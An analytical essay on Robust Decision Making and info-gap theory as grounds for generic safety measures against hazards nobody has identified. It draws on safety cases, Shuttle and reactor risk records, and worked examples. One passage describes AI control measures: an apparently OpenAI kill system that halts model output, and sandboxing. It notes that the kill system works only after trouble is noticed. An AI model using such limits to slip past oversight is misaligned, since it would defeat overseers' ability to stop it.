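# Robust decision-making and info-gap theory as justifications for safety measures against unidentified hazards

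## Safety measures that do not depend on a list of hazards

Robust Decision Making and info-gap decision theory are methods for choosing between options when nobody can assign reliable probabilities to what may happen. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, developed Robust Decision Making around the year 2000. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory. Both methods favour an option that stays acceptable over a wide range of conditions over one that does best under a single forecast. Planners have applied them to problems such as water supply and climate policy, where forecasts are poor and the effects of mistakes last for decades.

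Robust methods also seem to suit safety measures that limit harm without anyone having to say in advance what will go wrong. Examples are a containment building around a reactor, a bridge that can carry several times its expected load and a switch that halts a machine. Such measures are hard to justify with the usual safety analysis, which starts from a list of hazards and gives no credit for protection against anything else. Robust methods might justify them, or they might have the same limitation in a different form.

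### How a safety case works

A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm. In aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill many people, developers often write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case for using a drug pump on a hospital ward does not cover using the same pump in an ambulance.

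The safety argument usually addresses hazards one at a time. In the simplest diagram that Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues give in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, the top claim is that the system is acceptably safe to operate. It is supported by a claim for each listed hazard that the developers have mitigated it, and those claims are supported by evidence such as test reports and design analyses. For each hazard, the developers have to decide what counts as adequate treatment, which generally means estimating how likely the hazard is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. The whole argument depends on an assumption shown at the side of the diagram, "All hazards are completely and correctly identified."

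Hawkins and colleagues propose that developers support that assumption with a separate confidence argument, in which they explain why the hazard list should be believed and acknowledge the gaps in their knowledge. The evidence is mostly about who drew up the list, by what method, and from what records. A good process is a reason for confidence, but it cannot prove that nothing is missing.

Testing the finished system cannot replace the hazard-by-hazard argument for its safety. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) shows this for airliners, whose critical systems must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours. If a system has run for n hours without failure, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another n is about even. Testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or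 115,000 years. Prior confidence that the system contains no dangerous fault greatly shortens this. An assessor who starts out 95% confident can expect about 10n more hours without failure after seeing n. But that confidence comes from the hazard-by-hazard argument, so an incomplete list of hazards also weakens what the assessor can conclude from testing.

### Why nobody can know that the list is complete

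Hazard analysis is "not an exact science", as Bloomfield and Rushby put it, and even the best methods depend on the skill and experience of the people who use them. The design also changes during the analysis. If fire is a hazard, engineers remove fuel and sources of ignition. If that is not enough, they add a fire suppression system, whose possible failure is a new hazard. More hazards emerge when the engineers build the system.

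Changes made after a system enters service can have the same effect. NASA stopped using Freon when applying foam to the Space Shuttle's external tank, to comply with a workplace-safety directive. As a result, more debris struck the orbiter, and the risk of losing a crew rose by about 80%, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014).

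Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, holds that to make a compelling case, a team must have considered everything that can go wrong, so thoroughly that no new information could change the assessment. A team can try to meet that standard for the hazards it has thought of, but even in principle it cannot check that it has met the standard overall, because a list with one hazard missing looks complete to the people who wrote it.

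NUREG-1855, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidance on risk models for nuclear power plants, uses the term "completeness uncertainty" for uncertainty that arises from contributors to risk that the model leaves out. Some omissions are deliberate. Analysts may leave out earthquakes or accidents during shutdown, or they may lack an agreed method for modelling the effects of ageing. For these omissions they can do a bounding calculation, in which they make a pessimistic assumption about the missing item and show that it still adds little to the total risk. They cannot do this for omissions that nobody knows about, so the NRC relies on other methods for those, including safety margins.

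Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure how much the omissions matter in practice, using the record of rockets and reactors. For the Shuttle they took a risk model made after the loss of Columbia in 2003, which other analysts had used to estimate the true risk of losing the crew on each earlier flight. They then removed from the model what the two fatal accidents had taught NASA and compared the results. Just before the Challenger disaster of 1986, the true risk was about five times what a detailed analysis of the day would have given. By the 87th flight it was still about three times as high. Among launch vehicles, the ratio at the start of service was about ten for the Soviet Soyuz family, three for the American Atlas and close to one for Delta. Delta's designers had replaced the parts that proved unreliable in its predecessor, Thor, which had failed in five of its first ten launches.

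The reactor figures support the same conclusion. The 1975 American Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Worldwide, there have been three accidents with core melting in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 5,000. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only one of the three, Fukushima, to a risk that analysts already knew. They conclude that unknown and underappreciated risks are commonly four or five times as large as the known ones, and range from roughly equal to about ten times as large.

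Those ratios probably overstate how much risk hazard lists leave out. "Underappreciated" risks include hazards that someone had listed but whose risk was underestimated, and Benjamin and colleagues put the causes of both Shuttle disasters in that class. Three core melts are also a very small sample. Still, given this record, it is hard to argue that the omitted risk is usually negligible.

The gap is likely to be wider for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that conventional assurance rests on near-complete understanding of critical components, which they consider infeasible for systems that learn their behaviour from data. AI companies have still begun to take up safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning,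 the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

### Targeted and generic safeguards

A safety analysis names some hazards, called listed hazards, and omits others, called unlisted hazards. A targeted safeguard is a measure against particular listed hazards, while a generic, or hazard-agnostic, safeguard is meant to limit harm whichever hazard occurs.

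A fire suppression system is a targeted safeguard that helps against fire but not against software errors. Fault containment regions are more generic. Computer engineers create them by dividing a system into parts and controlling the connections between them, so that a fault in one part cannot spread to the next. This works in much the same way whether the fault began with a bad chip, a programming mistake or something no one has thought of. A safety margin is generic in a similar sense. A beam that can bear three times its expected load will survive double the expected load, whatever the source of the extra weight.

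The two kinds of measure overlap. After the Columbia accident, in which a piece of foam punctured the wing, NASA began to photograph the surface of each Shuttle in orbit so that the crew could look for damage and repair it. A photograph shows a hole whatever made it, and Benjamin and colleagues note that the inspections also protected crews against micrometeoroids and orbital debris, which were among the main risks of spaceflight. They make the same point about the clearer control-room displays that followed the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. A fix that addresses only one sequence of events has no such side benefit.

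AI developers use both targeted and generic measures. A filter that blocks requests for help with making nerve agents is targeted. OpenAI's *Control Room*, which the company described in November 2026, is closer to generic. This central system tracks the models running on OpenAI's research computers and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop model output if it goes down itself. Sandboxing, which means running a model in a sealed-off computing environment, is also closer to generic. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November 2026, describes sandboxing as the main protection during research.

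Generic measures do not protect against every hazard. A containment region does little about a fault that spreads by a route the designers overlooked. The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to intervene, so Control Room helps only with trouble that a person or a monitoring system has noticed. For this reason, engineers often combine several imperfect measures, a practice they call defence in depth.

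### Unknown probabilities and unimagined possibilities

The case for generic safeguards rests on ignorance, which comes in degrees. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) sets out a scale that many later writers on deep uncertainty have adopted. The scale starts with determinism, the unattainable ideal of knowing everything precisely. Next is statistical uncertainty, where people can describe what they do not know with probabilities, as with the failure rate of a valve that has a long service record. Under scenario uncertainty, they can describe a range of possible outcomes but do not understand the mechanisms well enough to say how probable each one is. An engineer who wonders how often saboteurs will attack a new kind of plant is in roughly this position.

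Recognised ignorance is a deeper level of uncertainty, in which people know neither the mechanisms nor the statistics, the scientific basis even for writing scenarios is weak, and people are aware of all this. Research may remove some of this ignorance, but some is irreducible. The scale ends in total ignorance, in which people are unaware that they do not know.

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's older, coarser division (1957) has only certainty, risk (the probabilities are known) and uncertainty (the probabilities are unknown, or not even meaningful). In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) match risk to statistical uncertainty and Luce and Raiffa's "uncertainty" to scenario uncertainty. The two lowest levels of Walker and colleagues, where unlisted hazards belong, then have no counterpart in the older scheme.

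The term "deep uncertainty" can hide the difference between a hazard whose probability is unknown and a hazard nobody has identified. It refers to situations in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. The encyclopedia definition that Mogensen and Thorstad quote covers both being able to list plausible alternatives without being able to rank them by likelihood, and knowing only that one does not know. These conditions leave a safety engineer in very different positions. Suppose an analyst at a chemical plant has included earthquakes in the risk model but has no estimate of their frequency. The analyst can try a low number and a high number and see which safeguards do acceptably well throughout. An analyst who has never thought about earthquakes cannot run this test, because the model contains no earthquake frequency to vary.

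The second analyst's condition is unawareness, which means failing to conceive of a possibility at all rather than doubting how likely it is. The earthquake is outside that analyst's state space, the set of possible conditions that an analysis considers. Mogensen and Thorstad think it plausible that unawareness marks the levels below scenario uncertainty, and total ignorance most of all. Philosophers and economists have theories of how a rational person should allow for unawareness. Most safety engineers are between the two analysts, because they cannot name the hazards they have missed but know from experience that there are probably some.

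Walker and colleagues advise matching the method to the level of uncertainty, and they illustrate this with two expeditions. Captain Cook could chart a course around the globe years in advance, whereas Lewis and Clark, crossing the unexplored western United States, knew that they would meet forks in the road but not where or when. For very uncertain situations, Walker and colleagues recommend either robust plans, which succeed in a variety of circumstances, or adaptive plans, which people can easily change on the way. Both are meant to reduce the harm from surprises rather than to eliminate surprises.

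### Rules for choosing

Arguments about robustness often use several elementary decision rules. Someone who maximises *expected value* multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and chooses the one with the highest total (or the lowest, if the outcomes are losses). Someone who follows *Laplace's rule* does the same calculation but treats all states as equally probable, having no reason to think one more likely than another. The answer can then depend on how finely that person divides up the states. For example, fire gets a larger share of the weight if "electrical fire" and "chemical fire" are listed separately.

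*Maximin* chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and it needs no probabilities. *Minimax regret* chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best option for that future. Under *satisficing*, the decision-maker sets a performance requirement, which is the worst outcome he or she will accept, and can choose any option that meets it.

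These rules differ considerably in how cautious they are and how much they require of the evidence. But applying any of them means working through a set of states, and a state missing from the set does not affect the answer.

### A choice between two safeguards

An invented example makes the problem concrete. A company runs a hazardous system, and its safety team has listed every hazard that it can think of. Listed hazards cause r incidents a year on average, and unlisted hazards cause x. An incident that no safeguard blocks costs 100, in whatever unit the company likes. The budget will buy one of two safeguards. T is targeted: it blocks 90% of the incidents that come from listed hazards and none of the others. G is generic and blocks 60% of both. The expected yearly losses are

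- with T: 100 × (0.1r + x) = 10r + 100x
- with G: 100 × (0.4r + 0.4x) = 40r + 40x

The team's best estimate of r is 0.10, or one incident in ten years. The team has no entry for x, so its calculation treats x as 0. T then loses 10r, or 1 a year, and G loses 40r, or 4 a year. A better estimate of r would not change this ranking, because T loses less for every positive r, so an analyst who considers only the listed hazards will always pick T.

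The example favors G by assuming that it blocks 60% of unlisted incidents. In a real case, someone would have to argue for that figure, and no one can test a safeguard against a hazard that no one has imagined. The example also leaves out the option of spending the money on a better search for hazards, which would move some incidents from x to r, where a targeted safeguard might block them.

G loses less than the other safeguard when x is more than half of r. With r at 0.10, both lose 6 a year if x is 0.05, or one unlisted incident every twenty years. The ratios from the Shuttle and from nuclear reactors would put x well above that, but only if they carry over to a different system and every underappreciated risk counts as an unlisted one. The team has no estimate of x, only good reason to suspect that it is above zero, so a justification for choosing G would have to work without one.

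## The case for Robust Decision Making: testing options against many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues would have the safety team test each safeguard against many values of x rather than ask it for a best estimate. Analysts who use Robust Decision Making (RDM) do this when people disagree about the forecasts, and they leave the question of which future is most likely until later.

### Agreeing on a decision without agreeing on a forecast

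Long-range forecasts have a poor record. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), the monograph that set out the method, gives examples ranging from declarations that humans would never fly to *The Limits to Growth*, a report from the early 1970s. Lempert and his colleagues think this record has discouraged policymakers from looking more than a few years ahead.

*The Limits to Growth* also shows how a forecast can stall a debate. The Club of Rome, a group of scientists and opinion leaders, used a computer model to predict that the world would soon run out of natural resources unless it immediately slowed their use. Sceptics could point out that new technologies had overcome such shortages since Thomas Malthus's time. Popper, Lempert and Bankes, writing in *Scientific American* in 2005, saw this as typical. Both sides have the same incomplete data but interpret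 it with different values and assumptions, so they don't reach agreement.

In a chapter of *Uncertainty in Climate Change Research* (Mearns, Forest and colleagues, 2025), Lempert adds that opponents can attack a sound policy by casting doubt on the forecast behind it. In the usual procedure, which Lempert calls "agree-on-assumptions", people first settle how likely each future is, and a calculation then ranks the options. In RDM, people start with the options, test them over a wide range of futures, and only then discuss the futures that affect the choice. Two officials who disagree about how severe climate change will be may still accept the same reservoir if it does well enough either way.

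Robust Decision Making uses computer models in an unusual way. In 1993 Steven Bankes, one of the method's developers, distinguished consolidative models from exploratory ones. A consolidative model combines known facts into a package that, once validated, can stand in for the real world. With an exploratory model, analysts work out what follows from many different sets of assumptions without giving any of them priority. They need exploratory models when missing data or competing theories make it impossible to validate a single model. Each run shows only what would happen if one set of assumptions were true, so the useful information comes from patterns across hundreds or thousands of runs.

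### The procedure

In *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, Helgeson (2018) explains the central steps using David Groves and Lempert's 2007 study of water supply on California's south coast.

The work begins with framing. The people involved in the decision list the uncertainties they face, the actions they could take and the measures they will use to judge success. Analysts then supply the relationships between these, usually as a computer simulation. In the choice between safeguards T and G, the uncertainties are r and x, the actions are buying T and buying G, the measure is expected yearly loss, and the relationships are the two loss formulas.

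Analysts next identify the candidate options, which may be an agency's existing plan, proposals from public debate or the best option under one forecast. Groves and Lempert considered 24 strategies, each a different combination of new supply projects and efficiency improvements. Their base case was the strategy that did best under the state water department's demand projections.

The analysts then run the simulation over a large set of futures. Each future is one combination of values for the uncertain inputs, and experts usually set the highest and lowest values for each input. The Californian model had 16 uncertain inputs, including population growth and household behaviour. Even three values for each input would give 43 million combinations, so Groves and Lempert sampled 500 and simulated each from 2000 to 2030.

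Analysts must score every run, either against a performance requirement or by regret. A requirement might be that a city's reservoirs have a 95% chance of fully meeting demand in any given year. Regret is more useful when some futures are bad for every option. Groves and Lempert used it, counting the base case as a failure in any future where its cost exceeded another strategy's by more than a set amount. Analysts often count an option as robust if it passes in a large share of the futures, though some apply minimax regret instead. Lempert holds that no criterion is best in all circumstances, and RDM analysts often choose one during the framing stage.

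The analysts now have a table of passes and failures that is too large to read easily. *Scenario discovery* is the search for a short description of the conditions under which an option fails. An algorithm looks for "boxes", which are ranges of values on a few inputs, such as "population growth above this rate and efficiency costs above that level". One common algorithm starts with a box around all the runs and repeatedly removes a thin slice, choosing the slice whose removal most raises the proportion of failures in what is left. Good boxes have high density, meaning that most of the runs inside them are failures, and high coverage, meaning that together they contain most of the failures. They should also be few and simple enough for people to remember. These aims conflict, so the user has to decide how much of one to give up for another.

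Groves and Lempert chose two boxes that together used only three of the 16 inputs. The base case built more supply than the region needed in "Soft Landing" and too little in "Rapid Growth". The boxes contained 75% of the failures, so a quarter happened under conditions that neither box describes. Their densities were 63% and 61%, which means the plan did well in more than a third of the runs inside each box. Helgeson sees these inaccuracies as a necessary trade-off for a description that decision-makers can use. They are a serious drawback if the purpose is to guard against rare failures, since a simple box is most likely to miss those.

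After this step, participants can consider probabilities, but they need them only for a few scenarios rather than for every combination of inputs. They can ask how likely "Rapid Growth" would have to be before another strategy looked better. They can also use the failure conditions to design a new strategy and repeat the test. Adding a strategy may change the regret of all the others, and therefore the boxes, so participants may repeat the process several times. Scenario discovery has since spread to other fields, and *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) applies it to green urbanism and its effect on stress.

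*Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) compares methods for handling uncertainty. It lists as an advantage of RDM that its inputs don't need probabilities, and as a drawback that exploring many futures takes a lot of effort.

### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, used an early form of the method to ask whether governments should subsidise low-emission technology as well as taxing carbon. In standard economic theory, a carbon tax is the most efficient policy unless markets fail. One possible failure is that early adopters make a new technology cheaper and better understood for everyone else, but have no reason to count that benefit when deciding whether to buy.

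Their model is agent-based, so it simulates many separate decision-makers instead of one average one. Each agent is a producer that chooses among high-, medium- and low-emission energy technologies, such as coal, natural gas, and renewables or new nuclear plants. The agents differ in how they trade cost against performance and in how much they dislike risk. They learn how well a technology works by sampling the experience of others. A technology's cost falls with use and equals C × N^(−β) after N total adoptions, where C is the cost of the first unit. With β at 0.1, each doubling of use cuts the cost by about 7%. Energy costs and climate damage both slow economic growth.

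The model has more than 40 parameters, and nobody knows the right values for many of them. Robalino and Lempert set a plausible range for each uncertain parameter, without assigning probabilities, and kept only combinations that fitted certain facts. The model had to reproduce the energy market and carbon emissions of 1995, and no technology could go from 1% to 50% of the market in less than 20 years. Even a 20-year rise would have been faster than any energy technology had achieved. A computer search found 1,611 combinations that met these conditions, yet they produced very different futures, with yearly emissions during the twenty-first century ranging from about one billion to over 30 billion tonnes of carbon.

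The study compared three policies:

- *Tax-Only* starts at $100 per ton of carbon and rises by 5% a year, but not above the estimated harm from emissions. It drops back to $100 if the world economy shrinks.
- *Subsidy-Only* pays 40% of the cost of low-emission technology. It ends for good once that technology has half the market, or if it has less than 20% after 15 years.
- *Combined* uses both.

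Robalino and Lempert used the 1,611 combinations to find which parameters most influenced the future market share of low-emission technology. The four most influential were how fast costs fall with use, how much agents learn from each other, how varied their preferences are and how much they dislike risk. The study then tested the policies only on a grid of values for these four and for climate damage, holding everything else at its average. It scored each policy by its regret, measured in the total value of world output from 1995 to 2045.

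Tax-Only did best in what Robalino and Lempert call the classical limit, where agents are alike, learn little from each other and see little fall in costs. Combined did better when these effects were more than negligible, and Subsidy-Only was never a good choice. Working backwards, they found that someone would prefer Combined if they believed there was at least about a one in three chance that early adoption brings important benefits to others. The threshold for β was also low. With varied and risk-averse agents, a value of about 0.1, a sixth of the estimate for natural gas turbines, was enough to justify the subsidy.

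Finally, they tried to disprove their own conclusion by searching roughly 5,000 further points by computer, over the full range of the parameters, for cases in which Tax-Only beat Combined. Tax-Only did better in some cases where agents learned nothing, or learned little and had identical preferences, which fits the earlier pattern. It also did better in some cases where energy costs had no effect on growth, a condition that the five-parameter grid could not have shown. At other points the results varied too much from run to run to tell the policies apart.

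This is good evidence about the model, but the test varied only the model's parameters, not its structure. In an earlier version, climate damage depended on each year's emissions instead of on the carbon dioxide that had built up in the atmosphere, and the results were less favourable to Combined. Varying the later version's parameters could not have revealed that. Robalino and Lempert acknowledge such limits. They call their account of how agents learn "almost certainly a poor representation" of real networks, and they offer only general recommendations.

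### Plans that change course

Both the tax and the subsidy could change in response to events. Advocates of RDM expect most robust options to be adaptive in this way, with some actions to take now, signs to watch for, and further actions to take if those signs appear. Such a plan can do well in very different futures because its later actions depend on which signs appear.

Helgeson illustrates this with a study of Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. If its managers build a new runway, the noise will certainly annoy people nearby, so they pay for insulation from the start. KLM, the main airline, might move its hub to Paris, so the managers attract other airlines as a hedge. They also monitor emissions from aircraft using the airport, and raise landing fees for the dirtier planes if emissions rise by more than 10%.

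In adaptive pathways, a branch of this work, planners prepare to switch between whole policies. They estimate the conditions under which each policy will stop being good enough and map which other policies they could still adopt at that point. A coastal town might raise its sea wall now and keep the land behind it free of buildings, so that it can add a second wall if the sea passes a set level. The town would judge today's options partly by the later choices they leave open.

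Lempert has recently made larger claims for this family of methods. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) asks how experts should advise a changing society when they and the decision-makers are "sure to be surprised". Lempert's answer is to use several models instead of one, keep learning, and work out robust solutions with the people concerned. *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (Lempert, 2025), a November essay, goes further and argues that experts should stop trying to say what will happen and help find policies that "generate good outcomes no matter what the future brings".

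An RDM analysis tests options only against the futures that analysts specify, and the choice of those futures can decide the result. If it could also test options against futures nobody had specified, it would immediately justify generic safeguards.

### Two safeguards in nine futures

Suppose the company from the earlier example runs a small RDM analysis. Someone on the safety team insists on including unlisted hazards, and the team tries three values each for the number of listed incidents a year (r = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20) and unlisted incidents a year (x = 0, 0.05 and 0.20). The company requires an expected loss of no more than 10 a year.

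| r | x | Loss with T | Loss with G | Regret of T | Regret of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 5.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 20.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 21 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 22 | 16 | 6 | 0 |

T meets the requirement in six futures and G in seven. T's maximum regret is 10.5 and G's is 6. G is therefore more robust on both measures, and the team reached this result without saying how likely any future is.

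*Scenario discovery* needs only a single box with one input here, because T fails whenever x is 0.20, whatever the value of r. That box has perfect density and coverage. The team had worked to estimate r and left out x, but within these ranges only x determines whether T is acceptable.

The team can also work backwards, as Robalino and Lempert did. If r stays at 0.10 and x is either 0.20, with probability p, or 0, then T loses 1 + 20p a year on average and G loses 4 + 8p. The two losses are equal when p is 0.25, so anyone who puts the chance of the bad case above one in four should prefer G.

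The company could also adopt an adaptive plan, buying T now and replacing it with G after the first incident that is not on its list. On average, that incident will take five years to occur if x is 0.20 and twenty years if x is 0.05. This plan may be reasonable if the company can survive one such incident, or if near misses give earlier warning. It is no use if the first unlisted incident is the disaster that the safeguard was supposed to prevent.

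Now suppose the team's manager finds x = 0.20 far-fetched and removes it. Six futures remain, and both safeguards meet the requirement in all of them. T's maximum regret falls to 1.5, while G's is still 6, so T is now the better choice. The choice changed because the team narrowed the range of futures, even though the safeguards are the same and nobody has learned anything about the hazards.

It also depends on the performance requirement. With all nine futures restored and a limit of 9 instead of 10, T still passes in six, but G passes in only five.

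In California, experts could use long records to set the range for population growth. A company has no such record for hazards it has never identified, and the manager can deny that the ratios from rockets and reactors apply to this system.

Advocates of RDM answer that the set of futures should be as diverse as possible, with some that match the worldview of each group involved, so removing an awkward future because it seems unlikely misuses the method. They also deny that the method is supposed to dictate a choice. In the volume by Mearns and colleagues, Lempert writes that the computer is there to help people deliberate, not to recommend a ranking of the options. Helgeson makes a similar point to philosophers, who may be puzzled that many of these frameworks have no clear rule for choosing. The frameworks' main contribution comes earlier, when people decide which options and states to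 consider.

The reply is somewhat persuasive in the company's case. Under RDM, a colleague who wants to include x = 0.20 only has to show that it is plausible, which is much easier than showing that it is probable. The manager has to give a reason for leaving it out.

But a wider range does not always favour the generic safeguard. If another colleague adds futures in which r is 0.50, G's maximum regret rises to 15, because T is so much better at blocking listed incidents. T's maximum regret stays at 10.5, so T now does better on this measure. A team advised to widen the range must still decide where to stop and which uncertainty to widen. The probabilist critics of robust methods suspect that teams make these decisions by judging likelihood, but call it plausibility.

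## The case for info-gap theory: how wrong can the estimate be before an option fails?

A team that uses Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory starts from a best estimate, lets the possible error grow without limit, and records how large the error can get before each option becomes unacceptable. The most robust option is the one that tolerates the largest error. The team does not have to decide how wide a range of futures to test.

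An info-gap is the difference between what people know and what they need to know to decide responsibly. Ben-Haim, a mechanical engineer at the Technion in Haifa, first used the idea to judge the reliability of structures and later developed it into a general theory of decision, according to the Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*. Researchers have since applied the theory to nature conservation, monetary policy and the inspection of shipping containers. People whose models are basically correct do not need the theory, which Ben-Haim describes in *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps* (2016) as one "for the epistemically impoverished".

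### From an uncertain load to a measure of robustness

Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* (2020) begin with a beam that rests on a support at each end and carries a load that nobody knows exactly. The analysis has three components:

- The *system model* gives the outcome of an option under given conditions. Here it is the formula for how strongly a load bends the beam.
- The *performance requirement* is, in this case, that the bending must not exceed the level at which the beam breaks.
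- The *uncertainty model* is a family of sets, written U(h), around the best estimate. Here U(h) contains every pattern of load that stays within h of the engineer's estimate at every point along the beam.

The number h is the horizon of uncertainty. When h is 0, the set contains only the estimate. As h grows, the set gains possibilities without losing any. The engineer does not know which pattern is the true one or how large h must be for the set to include it.

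Let L(a, u) be the loss from option a when the uncertain quantities have the values u, and let Lc be the largest acceptable loss. The robustness of the option is

ĥ(a, Lc) = max { h : L(a, u) ≤ Lc for every u in U(h) }

An option's robustness is the largest horizon of uncertainty at which the option still meets the requirement in every case. An option that fails at the estimate itself has a robustness of 0.

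Suppose the beam is 4 metres long, the estimated load is 4 kilonewtons per metre, and the beam breaks when its bending moment exceeds 20 kilonewton-metres. For an even load, the largest bending moment is the load times the length squared, divided by 8. The worst pattern in U(h) has an extra h everywhere, so the beam reaches its limit when (4 + h) × 16 / 8 = 20, which gives h = 6. The beam survives any load that stays within 6 kilonewtons per metre of the estimate, however unevenly it is spread.

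That figure shows how much error the beam can tolerate but not how much error there is. Ben-Haim says in *Info-Gap Economics* (2008) that the true error may or may not exceed the robustness. He also regards this as an advantage over maximin, which requires an analyst to know the worst case, though critics deny that the two methods are really different.

The engineer leaves the size of the sets open but has to choose their shape, which requires some knowledge of how the estimate might be wrong. For example, if a hidden load can only be on the left half of the beam, the engineer lets the error grow on that half and keeps it at 0 on the right half.

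Uncertainty can also turn out well, so Ben-Haim defines a second function, opportuneness. Let Lw be a windfall, meaning a loss smaller than the predicted one. Then

β̂(a, Lw) = min { h : L(a, u) ≤ Lw for at least one u in U(h) }

Opportuneness is the smallest error in the estimate that would make a windfall possible. A low value is good, because the estimate need only be slightly wrong for the option to do very well. *Introduction to Quantitative Info-Gap Decision Theory* (2026), the outline of a short course, still presents robustness and opportuneness as the theory's two decision functions. Designers tend to be cautious and put robustness first, but a chapter in *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* recommends using opportuneness to break ties.

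### The price of robustness

Under the estimated load, the bending moment in the beam is 8 kilonewton-metres. If the engineer required it never to exceed 8, the slightest excess load would violate the requirement, so the robustness would be 0. Ben-Haim calls this property *zeroing*. It holds for any option whose outcome can get worse as the error grows, so nobody can rely on such an option to deliver its predicted outcome.

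An option becomes more robust when people require less of it. Each extra kilonewton-metre of bending that the engineer accepts adds half a kilonewton per metre to the robustness. A graph of robustness against the requirement shows this trade-off for each option. The steeper the curve, the more robustness a given concession in performance adds.

Every option has zero robustness if it must perform as well as predicted, so this zeroing is not by itself a reason to reject the option with the best prediction. There can be a reason to reject it if another option gains robustness faster as the requirement is relaxed. Their robustness curves may then cross, in which case the preferred option depends on the requirement.

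Ben-Haim illustrates this with a hole drilled in a metal plate. Stress builds up around the edge of a hole, and irregularities in its shape increase it. The designer can leave the hole as drilled or polish it. The unpolished hole is expected to be perfectly round, with a predicted stress factor of 2.0, meaning twice the stress in the plate, but drilling may leave many small blemishes. Polishing removes them but makes the hole slightly off-round, which raises the predicted factor to 2.9. The two options are equally robust when the highest acceptable factor is 3.3. A designer who needs a lower limit should leave the hole unpolished, while one who can accept a higher limit gets more robustness from polishing.

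For models in which the worst outcome changes in proportion to h, Ben-Haim proves that two curves cross at a positive robustness if and only if the option with the better predicted outcome is also more sensitive to error.

New technology often fits that description, which is why Ben-Haim calls the problem the *innovation dilemma*. An innovation is predicted to do better than the standard method, but people understand it less well, so it may turn out much worse. Someone who goes by the prediction will always take the innovation. A robust satisficer takes it only if the requirement is too demanding for the standard method to meet reliably. But in the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Info-Gap Theory*, Ben-Haim calls the resolution of the dilemma "never unambiguous".

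The choice thus depends heavily on the requirement, and someone free to set it could often get whichever answer they wanted. Ben-Haim replies that people usually know what they need better than they know how wrong their models are. This is convincing in the case of an animal that must find enough food to survive the night, or a beam with a known breaking point, but less so for a company that has picked a tolerable yearly loss.

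### Saving the Sumatran rhinoceros

By the mid-1980s only a few small populations of the Sumatran rhinoceros were left. In 1987 Lynn Maguire and colleagues compared ways to save the species and found that captive breeding had the highest expected value. Conservationists tried it, but numbers did not rise, and capturing wild animals substantially harmed at least some populations.

*Robust decision-making under severe uncertainty for conservation management* (Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2005) reworks a simplified version of the decision, with three options and four possible causes of decline. An option's value under each cause is the probability that the population will survive for 30 years. Regan and colleagues assigned these probabilities by judgement, for illustration.

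| Cause of decline | Probability of cause | Captive breeding | New reserve | Translocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poaching | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Loss of habitat | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Demographic accidents | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Disease | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected value | | 0.195 | 0.14 | 0.095 |

Demographic accidents are chance runs of deaths or failed births, which can wipe out a small population.

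The study treated all the probabilities and survival figures as uncertain. At horizon h, each could differ from its estimate by up to a fraction h of that estimate, as long as the four probabilities added up to 1. At h = 0.5, for example, a survival figure of 0.2 could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3. For each option, Regan and colleagues found the lowest expected value that these errors allowed.

They report that captive breeding does better than the new reserve until h reaches about 0.15, after which the new reserve does better. If managers require an expected survival probability of at least 0.12, they should choose captive breeding, though it has little robustness at that level. If they will accept 0.07, the new reserve is the most robust option and tolerates errors of about 34%. No option can meet a requirement of 0.2 or more, since the highest estimate, for captive breeding, is 0.195.

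The table shows why the ranking changes. Almost half of captive breeding's expected value comes from its success against poaching, which has an estimated probability of only 0.1, and it is nearly useless against demographic accidents, the most probable cause. Its expected value therefore falls quickly if accidents are even more likely than estimated. The new reserve is mediocre against every cause, so its expected value falls more slowly.

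The exact crossing point is doubtful, because applying Regan and colleagues' formula to the numbers in the table gives about h = 0.41 instead of 0.15. The ranking still reverses, but only for managers who will accept an expected survival probability of about 0.07 or less.

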